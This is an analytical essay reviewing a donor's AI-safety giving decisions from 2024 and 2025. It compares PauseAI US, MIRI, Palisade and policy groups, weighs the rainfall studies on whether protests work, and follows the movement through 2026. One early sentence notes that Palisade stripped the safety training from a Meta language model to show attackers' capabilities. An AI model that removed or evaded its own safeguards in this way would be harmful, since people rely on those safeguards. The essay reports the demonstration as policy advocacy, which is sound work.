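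He ranked the Center for AI Policy third and Palisade fourth, but was nearly indifferent between them. Palisade demonstrates what attackers could do with AI systems. For example, it had removed the safety training from one of Meta's language models, and it planned to spend more time showing such results to policy-makers. The Center's staff had more political experience, and Dickens expected its blunt message to make it harder to raise money from institutions. He suspected that his friendships biased him toward Palisade, and said he might have ranked it third if he had not been trying to resist that bias.

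MIRI, one of Dickens's finalists in 2015, switched in 2024 from technical research to campaigning for a shutdown of frontier AI development. He thought highly of its leaders but believed it planned to address the general public rather than policy-makers. It also had more than 100 times as much money as PauseAI.

### A draft law and two reports

Dickens wanted to find organizations like the Center for AI Policy. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, the center promised to turn ideas into legislative text, lobby for that text immediately and tell policy-makers openly that it feared extinction.

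Its model legislation would have required buyers of advanced AI chips, which cost about $30,000 each, to fill out a one-page registration form. Developers of the most advanced systems would have needed government permits, granted based on the quality of their safety testing. The government would also have gained emergency powers to shut down a system that was going out of control. Dickens called the proposals "a breath of fresh air" because they specified who would have to do what.

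The Center was less committed to a pause than he was. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote in 2025 that the Center was not advocating a pause but wanted the government to be able to impose one. A revised version of the bill, published in April 2025 and meant to appeal more to Republicans, relied on mandatory private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if not satisfied with them. Green-Lowe acknowledged that these measures could not guarantee safety or permanently stop companies from deploying superintelligent AI.

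Dickens contrasted the Center's bill with the reports of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. His favorite of these reports recommended better risk management at AI companies. It proposed outside auditors but gave them no real power, and it proposed internal risk advisers who could challenge decisions but not make them. Dickens thought such advisers should be able to veto the release of a dangerous model. He also objected that the report recommended best practices from other industries, which companies already know about and which were not designed to prevent extinction.

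He was harsher about the think tank's response to a British government plan for regulating AI. The response mainly recommended reducing inefficiency, giving regulators enough expertise, identifying gaps in the rules and adapting to advances in AI. He pointed out that nobody would argue for the opposite and that the response did not explain how to do these things. He called it "mostly vacuous" and gave a 75% chance that the think tank's reports were not good.

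This criticism is fair to the recommendations he quoted, but the comparison favors the Center because a draft law has to be specific, while a consultation response comments on someone else's plan. Dickens had also only skimmed a few of the think tank's reports and discussed just two.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, commented that he thought the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did most of its good through private advice. His own views, which came largely from people he trusted, were negatively correlated with Dickens's ranking, though he found parts of the post quite helpful. Dickens's reply to Camille, that poor public work gives no reason to trust the private work, also applies to Stein-Perlman's point about private advice.

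The Center for AI Policy's record gives the commenters some support. Green-Lowe reported that congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to three bills, but he would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms. So donors could not check some of the most direct results of even the group Dickens praised for its openness. This makes published reports a weaker guide to an organization's value than Dickens assumed, but it doesn't help donors decide which private claims to believe.

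### Why Lightcone missed the top five

Dickens used made-up numbers to explain why he did not choose Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. Suppose there are ten categories of AI safety work, each worth 1 point on average, and Lightcone makes every category 20% better. A donation to it is then worth

10 × 0.20 × 1 = 2 points.

If well-directed policy work is worth 5 points, Lightcone beats the average safety organization but loses to a good policy group. With the other numbers unchanged, Lightcone would have to improve each category by more than 50% to beat the policy group. This result depends mainly on the 5, which reflects Dickens's existing belief in policy work. He acknowledged that a donor who was unsure which kind of work is best would have more reason to choose Lightcone.

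### Where the $40,000 went

Dickens accepts the standard argument that a small donor should give everything to the best organization. He still planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, his second choice, and $5,000 each to the AI Safety and Governance Fund and PauseAI Global.

He gave the Fund less because it was small and he did not want to supply too much of its budget. He gave to PauseAI Global before he wrote the post, when he thought it and PauseAI US were still one organization. He would otherwise have given that money to PauseAI US as well, though he did not regret the gift. He gave the remaining $30,000 to the best candidate that could use it.

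Dickens's Manifund record confirms $5,000 for each of the three organizations and lists some smaller gifts, including $200 to Lightcone. The other $25,000 for PauseAI US does not appear there, but he could have given it directly. He later reported giving the last $10,000.

His concern about the size of the AI Safety and Governance Fund was reasonable. The Fund's own record lists $12,600 in gifts through Manifund, $5,050 of it from him. The Fund later said it had raised roughly $23,000, less than half the minimum it needed to get the information it wanted, so it had not spent much of the money. A cheap project can still lack the money to start, and then the value of a $5,000 gift depends on whether other donors follow.

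### The argument about Open Philanthropy

As a rule of thumb, Dickens did not want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. He was 80% confident that it had bad judgment on AI policy, because it preferred respectable organizations that played down the risk of extinction, and it would not fund groups that worked against AI companies.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called this position bizarre. He could understand ignoring a funder's judgment, but not treating its approval as a reason to reject an organization. He would have been more sympathetic if Dickens's point was that Open Philanthropy's grantees were less neglected.

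Dickens replied that if Open Philanthropy avoided the approaches he thought most effective, its support for a group was weak to moderate evidence that the group was using a different approach. He added that the rule had not really affected his choices, because he had looked at what each organization did. Nanda still disagreed with some of the premises but accepted that the conclusion was reasonable if they were true.

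Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy then mentioned that the organization had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, which he had investigated himself. Palisade had passed all four of Dickens's tests, including the focus on existential risk. If Dickens had known about the grant and followed his rule strictly, he would have excluded Palisade, his fourth choice. The rule might help someone who had no time to investigate, but it was a poor substitute for the reviews Dickens had already done.

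### Samin's case against PauseAI US

Samin, whose organization Dickens had ranked first, made the sharpest criticism of the donation plan. He thought PauseAI was probably doing more harm than good, and that PauseAI US was worse than PauseAI Global. He recommended MIRI as the default choice for donors and said he had given it more than $60,000 since 2021. Because he recommended another group ahead of his own, competition for donations does not easily explain his criticism.

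One of Samin's complaints was that PauseAI's website had once said bad actors would more likely than not use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He thought anyone who knew about cybersecurity would dismiss the claim and then stop listening to everything else PauseAI said. PauseAI Global's leaders edited it after he spoke to them, but he doubted they had a way to prevent similar mistakes.

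His main example was a February 2024 protest that PauseAI US organized against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to Samin, OpenAI was only helping a defense research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and talking with the Pentagon about preventing suicide among veterans. He wrote that most of the protesters had come because of existential risk, and that those he spoke to felt deceived when they learned the details.

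Dickens had already read a public argument between Samin and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, about the protest. He agreed that the message was misleading, and said that intentional deception would be close to a dealbreaker for him. But he did not think Elmore had meant to deceive anyone, and he thought both of them had communicated badly. The episode slightly lowered his opinion of both organizations but did not change how he ranked them relative to each other. He wrote that PauseAI US was less competent than an ideal protest group but more competent than most that could exist.

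Greg Colbourn, a donor to both PauseAI groups, argued that activists should not wait for perfect organizations when the danger was so close. Samin answered that he wanted activists to act honestly, not to do nothing, and that manipulation would backfire. One misleading protest is limited evidence about an organization's overall effect, but it matters more for PauseAI US than for most groups because Dickens valued open advocacy partly for its honesty.

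### Errors and unchecked drafts

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, corrected the claim that MIRI would not address policy-makers. He said MIRI had a small team whose research was mostly for policy-makers and people doing related work, and that he had just spent a week in Washington, his third trip there that year, mainly meeting policy-makers. Dickens added a correction and raised his opinion of MIRI, but kept it in fifth place because policy was only part of its work.

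He also wrote that GovAI focused mainly on technical alignment research. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, questioned this, and another commenter, Erich Grunewald, said it was definitely wrong. Dickens looked again at GovAI's publications and agreed that they seemed to be mostly policy research. He did not investigate further because the answer would not affect his donation. The correction probably would not have moved GovAI into his top five, since he preferred advocacy to policy research. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the organization's work as AI governance, including research on how outsiders could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

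A commenter called Abby Babby argued that Dickens should have sent each organization its review before publishing, because many people would take the post seriously. Dickens had considered this, but he expected 28 conversations to take so long that he might not finish before making his donations for the year. He also worried that talking to the people involved would make him too polite to say harsh but true things, and he pointed out that they could reply in the comments.

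Another commenter, Jason, thought this was adequate for a post that was open about its limits and relied on public information. Larks, who used to publish reviews of AI safety organizations, disagreed. He had used a spreadsheet and a template email to manage his contact with organizations, gave them a few days to respond, and did not always accept their changes. He said a similar message to MIRI would almost certainly have caught the error. Babby added that readers of the original version might never see a correction.

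Larks had the better argument about the effort of contacting organizations, though he agreed that contact can make a reviewer too nice. Even if Dickens had written only to his five finalists, he would probably have caught the mistake most relevant to his choice, which was about MIRI.

### What happened to the top five

PauseAI US, Palisade and MIRI were still candidates in Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. The AI Safety and Governance Fund continued on a small scale. It had received an early grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on existential risk, but Samin reported in December 2024 that the full evaluation had gone less well. Two evaluators were positive, while a third worried that the project would flood effective altruism with people who understood little about it.

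Samin now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, which raises money jointly with the Fund. Their fundraising page, AIGSI × AISGF, says nobody receives a salary, even for full-time work. The Fund has also expanded from ads to a chatbot that discusses the danger from AI with skeptics. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) reported early ratings from only 24 responses, at least one from someone already convinced, which is too little evidence to support the title.

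The Center for AI Policy has closed. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found more money. By then it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, with at most ten full-time employees at any time. The newest entry on its website's *CAIP work* list is a report on whistleblowers from 19 June 2025.

The Center did not raise enough money. A former employee blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy and preferring research, but also blamed the Center's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly and putting people in unsuitable jobs. Its tax status may also have made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts, and many foundations cannot give to such groups.

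Dickens ranked the Center above Palisade partly because he expected institutions to dislike its message. On Manifund, he urged foundations to support it and explained that his own budget was too small. His entire $40,000 would have covered 2.5% of the $1.6 million the Center wanted for 2025.

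## What changed in 2025 and where the money went

Dickens gave to the PauseAI groups in 2024 because he guessed that protests work. During 2025 he checked that guess against published research, estimated what letters to legislators achieve, and wrote a report on AI safety for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. In November he announced that he would give $40,000, all of it to PauseAI US. He was more confident that protests work than he had been a year earlier, but no more hopeful about the outcome.

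### A bad plan that he prefers to the others

Dickens wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, but he doesn't expect to get one. He also doesn't expect milder regulation or alignment research to prevent extinction. As in 2024, he backed the plan he considered least bad.

He put his P(doom) at around 50%. A year earlier, he had made an offhand estimate of a 30% chance of extinction, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. He thought that if people survive, it will be through luck. Superintelligence might prove much harder to build than it looks, today's alignment methods might turn out to be enough, or an early disaster might frighten world leaders into acting. He thought each was unlikely, but that there was a decent chance that at least one would happen.

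Dickens admitted that he had no strong argument for ranking the pause first. His main reason was that the other plans are worse than people think, and he added that a pause is less hopeless than they think. MIRI had argued for a ban at length, but it is more confident of disaster than he is. He thought nobody had made the case well for people whose P(doom) is below 95%.

He had already made part of that case in his 2024 post, since 50% is far above the roughly 0.1% he thought the benefits of advanced AI could justify. But a donor can't tell from this whether a dollar spent asking for a pause does more good than a dollar spent on safety audits or alignment research, and Dickens had only his own judgment to support that comparison.

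He objects to softer regulation because he thinks nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction. He would want such rules if they existed. He still counts work on softer rules among the best things people can do, partly because he might be wrong about them and partly because some could make a ban easier later. Whistleblower protections and compulsory reporting would expose dangerous behavior at AI companies, and monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut systems down. A treaty might also be easier to reach if the United States, China and the European Union already had their own rules.

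He had also become more worried about problems that would remain even if AI did what its makers intended, such as misuse, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and people gradually losing control over their society. He thought a pause was the best way to handle these too, though he held that view weakly.

### What rain can show about protests

In *Do Protests Work?* (April 2025), Dickens looked for research that could show whether protests cause political change. Most studies find only that protests and public support go together, which would also happen if popular causes attracted more protesters. He kept only natural experiments, in which an outside event determines, roughly at random, where people protest.

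He found five, and most of them used rain. Unexpected rain keeps people home on the day of a protest but has no obvious effect on how they vote a year or more later. If the protesters' side does better in places that stayed dry, the protest is the likely reason. Researchers can test this by repeating the calculation with rain on other days, which should not predict the vote.

| Protest | Estimated effect | Check on the method |
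|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | Passed: rain on almost none of 627 other dates had as large an effect |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.48 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a combination of weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for more environmental spending up 0.90 points (not statistically significant); fewer birth defects | Passed |
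| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Failed: six of nine other periods also gave significant results |
| Violent protests of the civil rights era | White voters' support for the protesters' side down 5.56 points | None described |

The best-known study, *Do political protests matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013), found that good weather at the first Tea Party rallies led to more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Dickens's review misdates those elections to 2012.

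Dickens pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimated that when another 1% of the population protested, the protesters' side gained about 12 percentage points of the vote, with a standard error of 4. To allow for failed studies that researchers might have left unpublished, he then added an imaginary study for each real one, with equal precision and no effect. This cut the estimate to 6.4 points, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

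Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed its check. That was a sound reason, but he decided after starting the analysis, and leaving the study out raised the pooled estimate from 7.9 to 12. He hadn't fixed his method in advance, and he listed the changes he made. He also disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts. He told a commenter that he was only about 75% confident in his pooled results, and that much of the rest of his confidence came from weaker evidence. The pooled estimate uses only two studies, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

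Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that neither a null result nor a huge effect would have changed her mind much. She sees protests as a way to persuade people, show commitment and build a movement, and she doubted that a few historical cases could settle whether protests work. She has a point about the number of cases, but a donor choosing between PauseAI US and MIRI needs some evidence, and this was the best Dickens could find.

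### From national marches to small protests

All five studies cover large, widespread protests in the United States for causes that already had broad support, whereas PauseAI US holds small protests for a much more radical demand. When PauseAI Global appealed for money in 2026, the largest AI safety protest had drawn 300 people in London.

The Tea Party and Women's March studies imply between 3 and 13 extra votes per protester. At those rates, a protest of 300 would move roughly 900 to 3,800 votes, if voters had a candidate who supported a pause. This estimate may be too high. In the comments, Dickens noted that the Black Lives Matter study measured only effects within the same county and found a smaller effect per protester than the others. One possible explanation is that protests work mostly at a distance, perhaps through news coverage, in which case small protests that get little coverage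 would lose most of their effect. Dickens suspected that small protests help, but he was less sure of them.

He expects most of the value of funding the AI protests to come from a small chance that they grow a great deal, either by their own momentum or because some event suddenly alarms many people. The rainfall studies are relevant to the large protests he hopes for, but they don't estimate how likely a small movement is to grow that large. The AI protests had no big visible effect in the year after his first gift, which he had expected and counted as weak evidence against them.

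Later in 2025 he reviewed disruptive protests, such as Stop AI's blockades of company offices, and found mixed evidence. He thinks peaceful blockades are morally justified because the companies are endangering everyone, but he sees little sign that they work. Researchers disagree about whether radical groups help or harm moderate ones with the same cause. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* recounts that some studies find extreme actions alienate people from the whole movement, while at least one experiment found the opposite. Stop AI could therefore help or hurt PauseAI US.

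### Letters to Congress

PauseAI US also runs messaging campaigns, in which citizens write to their legislators about a particular bill. In May 2025 it asked people to oppose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and by November it was campaigning for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Dickens had not considered these campaigns in his 2024 comparison. After estimating their cost-effectiveness, he thought they might be the most important thing PauseAI US does.

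Dickens knew of no group besides PauseAI US that ran letter-writing campaigns on specific bills. MIRI and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, had web pages that helped people contact their representatives, but neither had run a campaign on a specific bill. This makes a gift to PauseAI US more likely to add something new, but it does not show that letters are the best form of advocacy. Dickens had some weak reason to believe that the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more cost-effective.

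The value of a campaign also depends on what people send and to whom, so the number of messages sent is a poor measure of success. Legislators' staff repeatedly say that personal messages in a constituent's own words work best, and form emails may even do harm. Letters are most useful when the legislator is still undecided.

### The case for funding animal work instead

Rethink Priorities had asked Dickens to cover AI-for-animals (work to make advanced AI good for animals and other non-human beings) in his report. At first he refused, because he still expected animals to fare well under an aligned AI. He changed his mind because of a simple argument about funding, which also revived the worry he had described in 2015.

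Suppose an AI aligned with human wishes has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. AI-for-animals gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, and the first dollars spent on a problem tend to do more good than later ones. An extra dollar for AI-for-animals might therefore do more good than one for AI safety, even though misalignment is the more likely disaster.

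The argument is easier to check with a figure for misalignment, which Dickens did not include in it. Take 50% as an illustration. Then the chance of an AI that is aligned but bad for animals is

0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.

Misalignment is five times as likely as the problem that animal work addresses. If the two problems are equally bad and equally easy to work on, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, then an extra dollar does more good in animal work once AI safety has more than five times as much funding.

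The threshold falls to about 3.3 times with the 70% chance of a good outcome for animals in his 2026 model. It rises to 20 times if the chance of misalignment is 80% instead and the other figure stays at 20%, because an aligned AI becomes less likely. The assumption that both outcomes are equally bad is harder to defend. For a utilitarian like Dickens, a future full of suffering animals could be much worse than an empty one, which would strengthen the case for animal work.

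He still gave to existential risk. He thought it would be more cost-effective than AI-for-animals if the two had equal funding, and that the kinds of existential risk work he liked best were perhaps even more neglected. This reasoning is reasonable, because comparing whole fields can mislead a donor who is choosing one small organization. PauseAI US, to which he planned to give $40,000, was small, and so was Sentient Futures, one of the animal groups he listed, which raised the same amount in a fundraiser at the end of 2025.

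He also argued that groups working for a pause help both causes, because a pause would leave more time for AI-for-animals. That is true if they succeed, but he doesn't expect them to, so the benefit to animals has to be discounted by the same low chance of success.

### Why PauseAI US again

In his September report for Rethink Priorities, Dickens named his four favorite kinds of work. Two were talking to policy-makers about existential risk and writing legislation on it. The list also included persuading AI developers to train models to be friendlier to animals and planning for animal welfare after advanced AI arrives, but it did not include protests.

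Dickens explained that he prefers political advocacy to protests in the abstract. But most information about political advocacy comes from the people who do it, and he doesn't trust them to judge themselves honestly. Political advocacy also gets more money than protests. PauseAI US had by then hired a full-time lobbyist, who had less experience than some other lobbyists but clearly focused on existential risk. So the donation would pay for some of the work Dickens ranked highest, as well as for protests.

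Dickens gave three reasons for choosing PauseAI US. He thought someone should be organizing protests, and he had doubts about Stop AI, the only other US group doing so. He also thought someone should be campaigning for and against particular bills. Finally, PauseAI US had little money and no support from grantmakers.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore put the year's budget at $440,000 and said she hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. Dickens's gift would have covered about 9% of that $440,000 budget, enough to matter to an organization with three staff members.

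The lack of grants can count for or against PauseAI US. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group for political reasons. This fits Dickens's view that Open Philanthropy has bad judgment about AI policy. But SFF, the grantmaker he trusts most, also gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round, after several smaller early grants. He can't dismiss that decision as easily, and his post did not discuss it.

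MIRI and Palisade were his other leading candidates. The launch of MIRI's book on the danger from AI had gone better than he expected. He liked MIRI's policy research because it starts from what would prevent extinction, while most groups start from what they could publish. He also gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus" for having been among his favorites since 2015. The bonus mostly reflects his trust in the people there, since MIRI now does very different work. His opinion of Palisade had barely changed, though it had not answered his emails about its finances.

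SFF was matching gifts to MIRI up to $1.3 million and gifts to Palisade up to $900,000. Dickens passed up these matches by choosing PauseAI US. The value of a match to a donor depends on whether other donors would have used it up anyway.

Dickens decided not to give more to the AI Safety and Governance Fund because he was less sure of its new chatbot. He had come to view the Existential Risk Observatory more favorably because its articles appeared in international media, so its base in the Netherlands mattered less.

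### Whom to trust

Dickens was more convinced than in 2024 that he had been right to decide for himself where to donate instead of relying on a grantmaker. He thought a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse. Some groups that had seemed likely to prioritize existential risk had then worked on something else or even increased the risk. He was especially wary of anyone who seemed to believe that superintelligent AI would be safe only if they built it themselves.

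Dickens made an exception for harm that nobody could have foreseen. MIRI's warnings seem to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which Dickens thought might turn out to be the worst thing that ever happened, but he did not blame MIRI. That is a fair judgment of MIRI's past conduct, but it is less reassuring about public warnings in general, because people now know that alarm about a powerful technology can also attract those who want to control it.

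### The options he left undecided

Most of Dickens's charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which cannot support political groups, so any gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations have to come from other money. He began looking at these options seriously only in late September and had too many open questions to choose one in time for the post.

ControlAI was Dickens's tentative favorite. It had persuaded British politicians to support its statement on AI risk and was expanding to the United States, which removed his main objection from 2024. He found it the most open about its work, and it was the only group of this type on his list that advocated a pause.

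Encode had helped sponsor SB 1047 and SB 53 in California and had filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Dickens liked its record but considered it less focused on extinction than ControlAI. The AI Policy Network worried him more, because it warned that an adversary might beat the United States to artificial general intelligence. He thought this warning could encourage an arms race, even if its writers did not intend that.

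Americans for Responsible Innovation looked well funded, but someone there told Dickens that its political action committee relied on small donors because the law caps each contribution. If so, large funders cannot replace them, and a modest gift may do more good than the organization's overall budget suggests. Dickens was put off by how little the organization disclosed about its work.

He was also considering two candidates for Congress, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who had sponsored AI safety laws in California and New York. Congress needs members willing to sponsor such bills, but Dickens thought both laws were far too weak to prevent extinction. He did not know whether either man would propose anything stronger, or whether a clumsy advocate might turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

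He said there was a good chance he would give to one of these options before the end of the year and promised to write about it if he did. He does not seem to have published a second part, or a donation post for 2026 by early December. Manifund lists no gifts from him after late 2024, but he can also give directly or through his fund.

Jens Aslaug, a reader, commented on Dickens's 2025 post that the series had inspired a large part of his donations. He had given almost $30,000 in the past year, 70% of it (about $21,000) to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. He could not be certain that he would have given that money elsewhere without the posts.

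### The movement in 2026

PauseAI US became more visible in 2026, as did the risks of associating with it. Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and PauseAI US demonstrated on Capitol Hill. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes a gathering of the movement with lobbying training, meetings with representatives and a protest.

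On 10 April, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledged that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI condemned the attack. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups denied he had ever been a member. Posting on a public chat server is weak evidence of a connection, but the attack drew press scrutiny to organizations that depend on public goodwill.

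ControlAI and PauseAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The endorsers are a much broader group than the people who worry mainly about extinction.

In October, protesters across the country demanded a freeze on rapid AI development, and some rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organizations, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but not PauseAI US.

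The walkout weakens one of Dickens's reasons for his gift, since PauseAI US and Stop AI are no longer the only groups organizing AI protests in the United States. It also makes his hope that the protests would grow seem more plausible. It is unclear how much PauseAI US contributed to that growth, and the new groups may care more about jobs or the power of technology companies than about extinction.

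Money was still short. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and needed more money within weeks, not months. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, and so has a stake in this, but the complaint matches what Dickens found a year earlier.
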